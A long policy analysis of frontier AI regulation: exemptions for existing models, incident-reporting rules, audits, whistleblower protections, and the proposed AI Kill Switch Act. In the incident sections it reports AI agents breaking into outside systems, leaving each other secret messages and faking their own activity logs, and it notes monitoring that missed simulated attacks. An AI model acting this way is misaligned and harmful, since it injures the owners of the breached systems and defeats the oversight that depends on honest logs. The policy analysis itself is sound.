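The US Clean Air Act of 1970 set federal standards for new power plants and factories but mostly spared existing ones, which many people expected to close soon. A company could avoid the cost of modern pollution controls by keeping an old plant running. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993), in *Differential Environmental Regulation*, studied American electric utilities and found that the stricter rules for new plants had slowed the replacement of old ones. They did not find a statistically significant effect on total emissions.

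An old plant could lose its exemption if the owner substantially modified it. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012) found some evidence that stricter enforcement of this rule discouraged upgrades, with owners spending less on the plants that stood to lose the most under it.

There is also evidence of a rush before a deadline. The United States tightened emission standards for new heavy trucks in 2007. *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation* (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2018) found that truck sales rose just before the standards took effect and fell just afterward. Buyers had bought early to get the older, cheaper engines.

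The AI Act creates a similar incentive for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, most systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply will be covered only if their designs later change significantly. The original text set the cut-off at August 2, 2026. The amended text sets it at the date the rules begin to apply, so postponing the rules also extends this exemption to systems released during the delay.

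For general-purpose models, the exemption only postpones the duties, but it is not always clear which models count as old. *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, explains that if a company released both the original model and a modified version before August 2, 2025, both have until 2027, and that neither does if both came later. The harder case is an old model that its developer keeps improving. The Commission's guidelines treat a developer's further work on a model after its main training run as part of the same model's life, so a developer could argue that an old model with a great deal of new training still has until 2027.

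Developers don't seem to have rushed to beat the European date, though. Epoch AI's data show that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on August 5, 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later. A company that badly wanted the extra two years would have had a strong reason to release its model the week before. Claude Opus 4.1 is weaker evidence than GPT-5, because Anthropic might have argued that it was only an update of Claude Opus 4, released in May.

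One likely reason is that little was at stake that August. The European Commission couldn't fine anyone for another year, and it had promised to treat companies that signed its code of practice as acting in good faith if they didn't meet every commitment at once. It had published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) on July 18, only 15 days before the duties began, which left developers little time to plan around them. A few weeks with a leading model on the market are also probably worth more to a developer than a delay in paperwork. An exemption from a costly safety requirement might have produced a different result.

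AI models become obsolete much faster than power plants. A utility can profit from a forty-year-old boiler, while a developer that didn't replace a two-year-old model would soon lose customers. Exemptions for existing models are therefore less dangerous than exemptions for existing plants, unless the old model's weights are public or newer products are still built on it.

SB 53 has no general exemption for older models, but it requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025, three weeks before the law took effect, so the statute required no report for that release. OpenAI publishes safety reports anyway, but a developer that didn't want to publish one would have had a reason to release its model before the law applied.

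### Ways to save time

Notice before training shortens D, the time officials need to find out. The AI Act's two-week deadline for notifying the Commission starts when a provider learns that a model will cross 10^25 operations. The law firm Steptoe advises companies to estimate the total before they start a large training run, so the Commission could receive notice before the run begins. Suppose a run takes ten weeks at a constant rate to reach 10^26 operations. It would cross 10^25 after one week, and even a provider that had not foreseen this would have to notify the Commission by the end of the third week. The Commission would then have seven weeks before training ended.

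It is less clear what the AI Office could do with these notices. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a notice must include an estimate of the computation and explain how it was made. Officials can't tell from those figures what the finished model will be able to do. Early notice gives the AI Office time to find experts and ask for documents, but the act gives the Commission no express power to stop a training run, so officials alarmed by a notice would need another legal power to act on it. The duty also concerns models that a company intends to release in the EU, so a developer that planned to use a model only internally in America could say that it had nothing to report.

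A duty triggered by a threshold can also shorten O, because nobody has to issue an order. The law could say that once a model passes a certain test of its hacking ability, the developer must stop using it until specified safeguards are in place. The developer would know what to do the same day, and a court could later decide whether it had complied. Compute could still serve as the first filter, as Heim and Koessler recommend, and whether a training run may continue would then depend on the test results.

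Signatories to the EU's code of practice promise to assess severe risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable. Letting developers make that judgment themselves saves time, but it leaves the decision with the party that most wants to continue. A threshold set by someone else would take longer to write but would be harder for the developer to dispute.

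Standing emergency powers reduce R to zero and make O very short. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, three days after one crashed in Ethiopia, the second such crash in five months. The agency already had the power to do so, and airlines knew where every plane was. Several bills in Congress would create emergency powers to shut down AI models.

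Officials could misuse such a power by acting on weak evidence, as Anthropic accused the Commerce Department of doing in June. A time limit would reduce the damage from a mistake. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing the other side, but the order ordinarily expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. An emergency order against a model could expire in the same way unless the government showed its evidence to a judge. That limit would also have given Anthropic a hearing before the dispute ended, although 14 days is still almost a third of the median lead.

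Drug law has tried most of these methods, because chemists can change a banned molecule faster than officials can ban the new one. In 1984 Congress let the attorney general ban a dangerous new drug temporarily, with 30 days' notice, while the slower permanent procedure continued. In 1986 it made drugs illegal automatically if they were "substantially similar" to banned ones and meant for human consumption. Officials no longer had to list each drug, but lawyers then had to argue over what counted as similar.

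In 2018 the US Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned a class of chemicals related to fentanyl. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that police had encountered far fewer new substances of this kind since then. The ban may explain only part of the drop, because China, a major source, also banned the class in 2019. Still, this suggests that a rule for a well-defined class can address products that nobody has made yet.

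An AI law could likewise define the models it covers relative to the frontier. The AI Act partly does this already, because its underlying test for systemic risk is whether a model matches or exceeds the most advanced models. That standard rises as the most advanced models improve, while the training compute threshold of 10^25 operations stays fixed until the Commission changes it. A legislature could also set the threshold as a share of the largest known training run.

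A relative test measures a model's rank, which is a poor guide to danger. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon in 2027 can still do so in 2029, even if ten better models exist by then. Automatically dropping it from the list because it no longer ranked near the top would free small companies from paperwork but also remove duties that still mattered. A law could avoid this by keeping duties on any model with a specified dangerous ability, however old it is, and using the relative test only to decide which new models to examine.

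### The objection that early rules fix the wrong things

All of these remedies require legislators to act before they know much about the technology. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still change it easily but can't foresee its harms. By the time the harms are obvious, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

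The history of the AI Act supports him. If the EU had adopted the 2021 proposal at once and unchanged, the law would have contained no specific duties for the models that soon caused the most concern. Even close to the deadline, officials were still changing basic definitions. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the Commission's working paper earlier that year proposed a training threshold such as 10^22 operations for identifying a general-purpose model. The final guidelines in July used 10^23, ten times as much. A company that relied on the working paper, and whose model fell between the two thresholds, would have prepared for duties it probably didn't have.

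A mistaken early rule can also do lasting harm. Companies build departments around it, consultants sell advice on it, and large developers may come to like it because their smaller competitors can't afford to comply. Running outdated tests also takes engineers' time away from useful ones.

Collingridge's answer was to favor decisions that are easy to correct if they prove wrong. For AI, this favors rules about information over rules about design. If a government requires developers to report large training runs and later finds the reports useless, it can abolish the requirement, and the companies will have lost only some staff time. If it requires a particular safety method, developers may build their models around that method, which would then be hard to change. Early reports would also help with the first half of the dilemma, because officials would learn about the harms sooner.

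A rule that is easy to correct may still go uncorrected. The Commission can raise its 10^25 threshold without a new act, but it hadn't committed to doing so by April 2026. An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a rule if they want to keep it, but the rule can also lapse because they are busy, as the Defense Production Act did for several weeks in 2025.

The case for acting early is strongest where the effects of waiting can't be reversed but the rule can. If a government wrongly delays the publication of a model's weights by a month, the developer loses sales and researchers lose a month of work with the model, but if it wrongly allows publication, it cannot get the copies back. This reasoning is less convincing for a long ban on training. If one country mistakenly stopped its developers from training models for a year, their best researchers might move abroad and competitors might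 take their customers, and lifting the ban would not bring either back.

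## How governments find out about violations

Rules about information are easy to correct, but they work only if someone notices a problem and reports it. In the best-documented AI incidents of 2026, the victim or the developer noticed the problem first, not a regulator.

### The incidents of 2026

On June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved data that wasn't public. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces what happened next through emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10, 83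 days after the breach.

OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office didn't hear about it for nine days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He agreed that the breach might not have been discovered without the email.

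Of those 83 days, up to 54 passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, and at least another 29 before it told the agency. A law that requires prompt reporting can shorten only the second period. A 72-hour deadline would have required OpenAI to report the breach by about August 15, still eight weeks after the agent got in. To shorten the first period, developers have to monitor their models. OpenAI has asked California to require monitoring for this kind of conduct during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

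Hugging Face detected the July attack on its systems and shut it down on its own, KQED reported. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates Hugging Face's public disclosure to July 16. That day, OpenAI contacted the company to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. OpenAI didn't realize that its own agents were responsible until July 20, a week after the attack ended.

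Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found three incidents since April in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside companies, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. It disclosed them on July 30, when the oldest was at least three months old. In September, Google confirmed intrusions from May. Mission Local writes that Reuters reporters tied OpenAI to another, previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website.

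Anthropic started searching its records because of what had happened at OpenAI, so the evidence may well have been there for months before anyone looked. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organizations of incidents involving its agents. The week before Kwon testified, OpenAI said it was using around 7,000 dedicated chips to search about 50 petabytes of data for such incidents.

### Incident reports

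California, New York and the EU all require developers to report serious incidents, but on different schedules.

| Rule | Deadline | Clock starts when the developer | Report goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | Discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Determines that an incident occurred | Department of Financial Services |
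| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Learns that its model was involved | AI Office |

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In California, that urgent report can go to the police or any other suitable authority. The AI Act itself only requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code sets the number of days. A proposed federal law, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department.

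These deadlines apply only to reportable incidents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require actual harm: death or injury caused by tampering with or stealing a model's weights, death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. If a foreign spy agency stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would have nothing to report under this definition until someone was hurt.

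The fourth category covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied these conditions to the Hugging Face attack in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, in a test designed to measure hacking ability, not to provoke deception. They were less sure that the attack met the catastrophic risk condition, because it injured nobody and did limited financial damage. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so Arnold and Llerena concluded that arguably none of the three laws would require a report.

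California agreed. On August 10, Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold". METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risks, published their investigation 16 days later. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs looks much like deceiving a developer to avoid its monitoring, so the case for a mandatory report is stronger than when Snow spoke. It is still debatable whether the attack showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the developer is the first to decide that.

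Arnold and Llerena object to requiring a report only when an incident involved deception or a growing risk, because officials need the report to find that out. They would instead require a short notice of any unexpected event that reveals dangerous abilities or failed security, with more details later if officials ask.

A state report would also have contained very little information. California requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. OpenAI's voluntary account of the attack was 37 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

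The EU's code is broader and sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models in the attack, and if OpenAI had placed it on the EU market by then, the company arguably owed the AI Office a report by July 25. Australia had no dedicated rule for AI incidents. Its government is now considering one, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome.

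### Published frameworks and outside audits

SB 53 also relies on the public to read what companies publish. Anyone can compare a developer's safety framework with its transparency report for a new model, as the Midas Project did within days of GPT-5.3-Codex's release. These comparisons cost the state nothing, but they reveal only contradictions between a company's own documents, and the company may redact anything that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. The company must keep the unredacted version for five years, so the attorney general could ask for it later.

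ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement dependent on media reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

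Outside audits are meant to fill this gap. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required them every year from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, but legislators dropped the requirement. Illinois became the first state to require them. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. MS Law Group's *Illinois takes aim at frontier AI* says the auditor must check whether the company follows its framework, whether its internal controls work, and whether there are material gaps. The company publishes a summary, and regulators get a redacted version.

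An auditor with access to internal records can catch a company that promised a test and never ran it, which no outside reader could do. But if a developer breaks its framework on a random day, the next annual audit will begin about six months later on average. A company that promised little can also pass easily if the audit only checks whether it followed its own framework.

The auditor may also lack independence, because the developer hires it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Some factories were instead assigned auditors at random, who were paid from a central pool and had some of their readings rechecked by other inspectors. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the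 factories they audited polluted less. Judging whether an AI company's controls work is harder than measuring pollution, which gives an auditor who wants to please the company more room to be lenient. Illinois would probably get more honest audits if it assigned the auditors itself.

### Evaluators inside the company

An outside evaluator embedded in an AI company could notice a problem in days. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

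The investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives some idea of what outside researchers can learn. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis, and the public knows about the faked logs because of this work.

OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. Mission Local reports that the researchers could examine events from June 26 to July 13 (Fortune says July 7 to 13), although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to look into how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated the attack. A regulator would care most about those questions, since they bear on whether OpenAI was careless. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*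 reports that METR has since said a full investigation would require the ability to run the models involved, complete transcripts and interviews with staff, and that the work could take weeks or months.

Federal rules give resident inspectors at American nuclear plants the same immediate access as regular employees, and forbid the plant from warning staff that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks it to. An AI evaluator embedded at a developer by invitation has none of these rights, and can't report anything the company has made confidential to a regulator unless a law or the contract allows it. Embedded evaluators are therefore a weaker check on a developer that wants to hide violations, though they could still be very useful to one that wants to find its own mistakes.

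### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal what a company has left out of its reports, and can do so the same day. SB 53 forbids a developer to punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues.

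Large developers must also run an internal channel through which employees can complain anonymously. They must update the employee every month on their response and share complaints with their directors every quarter, except any director the complaint accuses.

These protections cover only the few employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That might not include an engineer who comes across a breach while fixing a server. Contractors were removed from the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis. Employees who aren't covered can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations to a government agency.

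The narrow definition of a critical safety incident also makes it riskier for employees to report problems. Suppose a member of OpenAI's safety team had wanted to tell the attorney general about the Medicare breach on August 12. SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report the breach, so the company's silence wasn't a violation, and a breach of a statistics portal fell far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The employee would have needed to show that OpenAI had broken its own framework or some other law, and few people would risk their jobs on being able to do that.

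The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York rely on the state's general labor law. Illinois copied California's approach, including the anonymous channel, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered reports of AI Act violations since August 2, 2026, protects more people because it includes contractors, former employees and job applicants as well as current staff. The AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025.

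Whistleblowers can report only violations that someone has noticed. The Medicare breach may have been unknown to every OpenAI employee until the company searched its records.

### Records held by cloud and chip suppliers

A cloud company knows who rented its chips, how many and for how long. A training run of 10^26 operations occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks, so the cloud company's records could reveal a run that a developer failed to report. The cloud company also has less reason than the developer to hide the run.

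California considered using these records. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025) describes a version of SB 53, dated September 2, 2025, that required operators of computing clusters to obtain specified information about their customers. The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed four weeks later doesn't include that requirement. The federal rule proposed in January 2024 would have covered only foreign customers.

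Billing records can't show what a model can do or whether its developer tested it. They would not have revealed any of the 2026 intrusions, because an agent that breaks into a website uses very little computing power compared with a training run. A developer that owns its data centers has no cloud supplier to report on it, and Google is itself one of the largest cloud companies. Chip sellers' records would help with such companies, but would show only how much computing power the companies had bought.

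### Who reads the reports

California sends its reports to an emergency agency known mainly for handling disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. The agency must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public, including victims such as Hugging Face. Illinois also chose its emergency agency. Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act* says the agency will have to build the capacity to handle incident reports, quarterly risk summaries and audits, though Carahsoft sells technology to governments and so has a commercial interest in that claim. New York is setting up an office in its financial regulator and will charge developers fees to fund it, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York governor signs sweeping AI safety law*. That gives New York a steadier source of money and an agency used to supervising large companies.

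In 2025 the European Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff. Far fewer are available to examine frontier models, because the total includes lawyers, economists and administrators, and the office also promotes AI research and investment. The staff who examine models now have to read replies from more than thirty companies.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and can't punish anyone. Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in 2024. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to search its own records for incidents, a rate that would have used up the institute's allocation in less than three weeks.

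Governments also compete with AI companies for the few people who understand frontier models. Of the about twenty people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing SB 53, one had joined California's Office of Emergency Services by the time it was published, one had joined Anthropic and one had joined OpenAI. The report says California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, and needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

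Information that one agency receives may not reach another that could use it. SB 53 lets officials pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the federal government, but doesn't give them the same permission for summaries of risks from internal use. Arnold and Llerena find this limit confusing, because those summaries are perhaps the most likely to matter for national security.

### Whether penalties encourage silence

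In California, a large developer that fails to report an incident can owe a civil penalty, but only if it discovered the incident, which gives companies a reason not to look closely. New York's wording may be easier to exploit, since a company that is still investigating can say it hasn't yet determined that an incident occurred. Kwon's explanation for the Medicare delay, that OpenAI wanted more facts, would fit that excuse well. A legislature could count the reporting deadline from when the developer has good reason to suspect an incident, and let it correct the report later, which California already allows.

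Arnold and Llerena see a similar problem with risk assessments. A company that must hand over any assessment it makes, but doesn't have to make one, is better off making fewer or less careful assessments. SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of internal-use risks. Large developers' frameworks must cover those risks, but the developers decide how thorough the assessments are.

A company's lawyers probably worry less about the fine for reporting late than about a candid report being used against the company in a much larger case. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack less than three months after the company published a detailed account of it. A lawyer might reasonably advise another developer to say as little as possible.

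American aviation rules reward pilots for reporting violations promptly. Pilots can report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before the Federal Aviation Administration sees the reports. The FAA normally won't fine a pilot or suspend a license over an unintentional violation that the pilot reported within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. An AI law could similarly waive its penalties for developers that report violations quickly and honestly, keep the heaviest penalties for concealment, and still let victims sue.

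A waiver makes sense only if staying silent is risky, and for most of 2026 it wasn't. Hugging Face noticed its attackers, but Services Australia might never have known about the Medicare breach. A company deciding whether to report such an incident has to consider how likely others are to find out. Audits with real access, searches of old records and protections for employees who speak up all raise that likelihood, which gives developers a stronger reason to report first.

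## Carrying out an order to stop a model

Officials can't switch off a model remotely, even with clear evidence of a violation and a lawful order. Someone who controls the computers has to do it, and who that is depends on whether the model is in training, in use inside the company, offered to customers over the internet or already published.

### Who has to act

An engineer can stop a training run with a single command. Runs often stop for other reasons. Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model stopped 466 times in 54 days, mostly because of hardware faults. Developers therefore regularly save copies of the partly trained weights, called checkpoints, and restart from the latest one. If a court later overturned an order to stop, the developer could resume from its last checkpoint. It couldn't recover the lost time or the cost of idle chips, which would be $2.4 million a day for 50,000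 chips rented at $2 an hour each.

An order to stop training also has to cover the model's checkpoints. A run stopped 90 percent of the way through may leave one nearly as capable as the finished model would have been, and the developer could start using it.

To stop a model used only inside the company, staff have to cut off access for both their colleagues and any AI agents that run on the model. An agent may already have copied a password or left a program running on someone else's computer, and stopping the model doesn't undo that. As Axios explains in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), a powerful system can run across many computers, so it can't be stopped by unplugging one machine.

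After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI set up an AI monitor that alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. The staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, although it is easier to catch an attack in hindsight. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. Half of the attacks escaped detection in all ten runs, and the monitoring caught only eight of the 40 every time.

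A developer can quickly cut off a model it serves over the internet, as Anthropic did in June. Cloud companies that resell the model may have to cut off access too. The developer can restore access later, but it can't undo the disruption to customers or recall answers they already received. It also might not control copies on customers' own systems. Judge Lin accepted evidence that Anthropic couldn't shut down a model the Pentagon had installed, so the Pentagon's staff would have to do that.

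If a model's weights are public, a platform such as Hugging Face can stop offering downloads, but only the people who already hold copies can delete them.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The European Commission can restrict or recall a model, but Congress has never given an American agency a power designed for this purpose. On July 23, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to create one. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down their models and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

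The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at American cloud prices. If a chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is realistic for Nvidia's H100, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations. This is slightly below California's threshold of 10^26, but the number of operations would rise automatically as computing got cheaper.

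The duties would apply to a company that runs such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar mechanism, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. As with California's penalties, a company in its first year of sales would be exempt. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the bill as covering only systems offered to third parties. But the definition of a covered system depends only on computing cost, so a company that qualifies through one product might also have to be able to shut down its unreleased models. The secretary would have to update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and then every year.

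The secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include interference with a lawful instruction to shut a model down, and unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in economic damage. They also include loss of control and a model's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.

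Under the bill, loss of control means that a model pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, even if no one is harmed. Examples include changing safety restrictions without permission and gaining unauthorized access to its own weights. *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) describes an agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April, then wrote that it should have asked first. The secretary could arguably treat a similar mistake by a covered model as a loss of control, although any resulting order would have to be proportionate.

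The definition of a covered incident is narrow in another respect. It probably excludes demonstrations of jailbreaks, because a jailbroken model does what its user asks. Lieu cites the June order against Anthropic as a reason to pass the bill, since officials had to improvise with a trade law. But the known evidence in June was a tester's demonstration of a jailbreak, so the bill probably wouldn't have given the secretary power to act on it.

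The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack on Hugging Face began in a test. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* objects that this exclusion leaves out the events that alarmed legislators. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left their controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the attack was still part of "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

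The secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. No judge would have to approve the order first.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The company reports an incident | 15 days after learning of it |
| The company preserves the weights and usage data, notifies users and confirms that it has obeyed | As soon as practicable after the order |
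| The company asks the secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order |
| The secretary decides | Five days; silence counts as a refusal |
| The company appeals to the D.C. Circuit | 60 days after the order |

The Department of Homeland Security would then verify compliance, by inspecting the company's premises if necessary. Because the company keeps the weights, it could switch the model back on if it won its appeal. But a request for reconsideration doesn't suspend the order, and the bill sets no expiry date for orders. The model might have to stay off for months while the company waited for a ruling, unless the court suspended the order.

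The bill doesn't mention training runs. An order to stop a model from producing answers would interrupt reinforcement learning, which depends on those answers. It might not stop the earlier stage of training, in which a model learns to predict existing text.

A company that lacked a working shutdown mechanism could owe up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an emergency order up to $20 million a day. The department would have to offer a hearing before imposing either penalty. A technical defect wouldn't count as a violation if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose shutdown mechanism failed in a real emergency might therefore avoid a fine by repairing it three weeks later.

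On November 26 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. House Democrats had elected Lieu caucus chair eight days earlier, and he wanted Congress to pass the bill before the session ended on January 3. If it did not, he could reintroduce the bill in a House controlled by his party. Lau and colleagues report that Moran co-chairs a new AI safety caucus that has more than two dozen House members from both parties.

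### Objections to the bill

CyberScoop's commentary argues that a shutdown mechanism is a built-in weakness, because an attacker who gained control of it could disable AI agents that banks, power grids and water systems had come to depend on. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) also warns of new dangers to critical infrastructure.

The CyberScoop piece compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls while guaranteeing the government access. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the serious flaw that the researcher Matt Blaze found in 1994 let users evade the government's access and didn't let strangers listen in. The bill also doesn't give the government a key. Officials would order the company to stop the model, and its staff would do so with controls that a company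 serving a model over the internet already has.

The objection is stronger for models installed on customers' own systems. If the department's rules required a developer to be able to shut those down too, the developer would have to add a remote connection that doesn't exist now. Such a rule would let Anthropic disable Claude during a military operation, as the Pentagon feared it could.

Lieu replies that manufacturing plants, subways and power grids all have kill switches, and that the bill favors restricting a model before shutting it down. The bill does tell the secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and whether to require milder measures such as slowing a model or moving users to an earlier version. Moving to an earlier version would help a water company only if that version were ready to take over.

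CyberScoop's commentary also asks why a foreign government would buy American AI agents that Washington could order offline. In a statement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, predicts instead that customers will prefer developers who can stop their agents. Foreign buyers already have some reason to worry, since the June order cut them off without any kill switch law.

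In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute warns that a government kill switch over any information technology would be "extraordinarily dangerous" if officials abused it. According to the article, Congress abandoned a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" partly because of fears for free speech.

Lieu answers that the government has already taken models offline, without defined thresholds or milder options. The bill would add both, along with a report to Congress and a way to go to court. But it wouldn't repeal the Commerce Department's export powers, so an official could still bypass the new procedure by sending a letter like the one in June. The broad definition of loss of control also gives the secretary a great deal of discretion.

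The copy of the bill from Lieu's office has a drafting date of July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which weakens the concern, also described in Reason, that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to it. Thierer's doubt that the government could act quickly enough is more persuasive. OpenAI needed a week to trace the attack to its own agents, so the secretary wouldn't have known which company to send an order to.

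### When the developer refuses

If a developer ignored an order, the government could ask a federal judge for an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. It would need a legal basis to seek one, too. The Kill Switch Act would let the attorney general sue for "appropriate relief", and the Federal Trade Commission can already seek injunctions against unfair or deceptive practices.

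A company that defies an agency order can often argue later that the order was unlawful. Doing the same with a court injunction is much riskier. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the Supreme Court upheld jail sentences for Martin Luther King Jr. and other civil rights leaders who had marched in defiance of an injunction. It held that they should have first asked a court to lift it, even though the injunction raised serious constitutional questions.

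Defying an injunction is contempt of court. A judge can fine the company until it obeys, or jail the people responsible. In 1988 the city of Yonkers, New York, refused to carry out a housing desegregation plan it had agreed to. A federal judge fined the city $100 on the first day and doubled the fine every day. The city council gave in as the fine approached the ceiling of $1 million a day set by an appeals court. Without a ceiling, a fine that grew this way would pass the Kill Switch Act's maximum of $20 million a day on the nineteenth day.

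A judge generally can't use civil contempt fines to make a company do the impossible, such as deleting copies of weights that strangers have downloaded. Under *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), civil contempt is also inappropriate if there is a "fair ground of doubt" about whether an order barred the conduct. An injunction that only told a developer to "stop" a model might leave doubt about whether it covered checkpoints, internal copies and successor models.

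A cloud company could stop a developer that rents its computers. In January 2021 Amazon gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before cutting off its servers. Amazon acted under its contract with Parler, without a government order, and a developer's cloud contract might allow the same. Google owns many of its data centers, so this wouldn't work against its models.

The government could use an injunction against the developer to compel a cloud company to act. Under federal court rules, an injunction also binds anyone who knows about it and is "in active concert or participation" with the developer. In 2015 a federal judge in New York applied this rule to Cloudflare, which had kept providing internet services to a music piracy site. In *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), however, an appeals court refused to apply it to a website that merely left defamatory posts online. A cloud company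 that kept running a forbidden model on thousands of chips would look more like Cloudflare.

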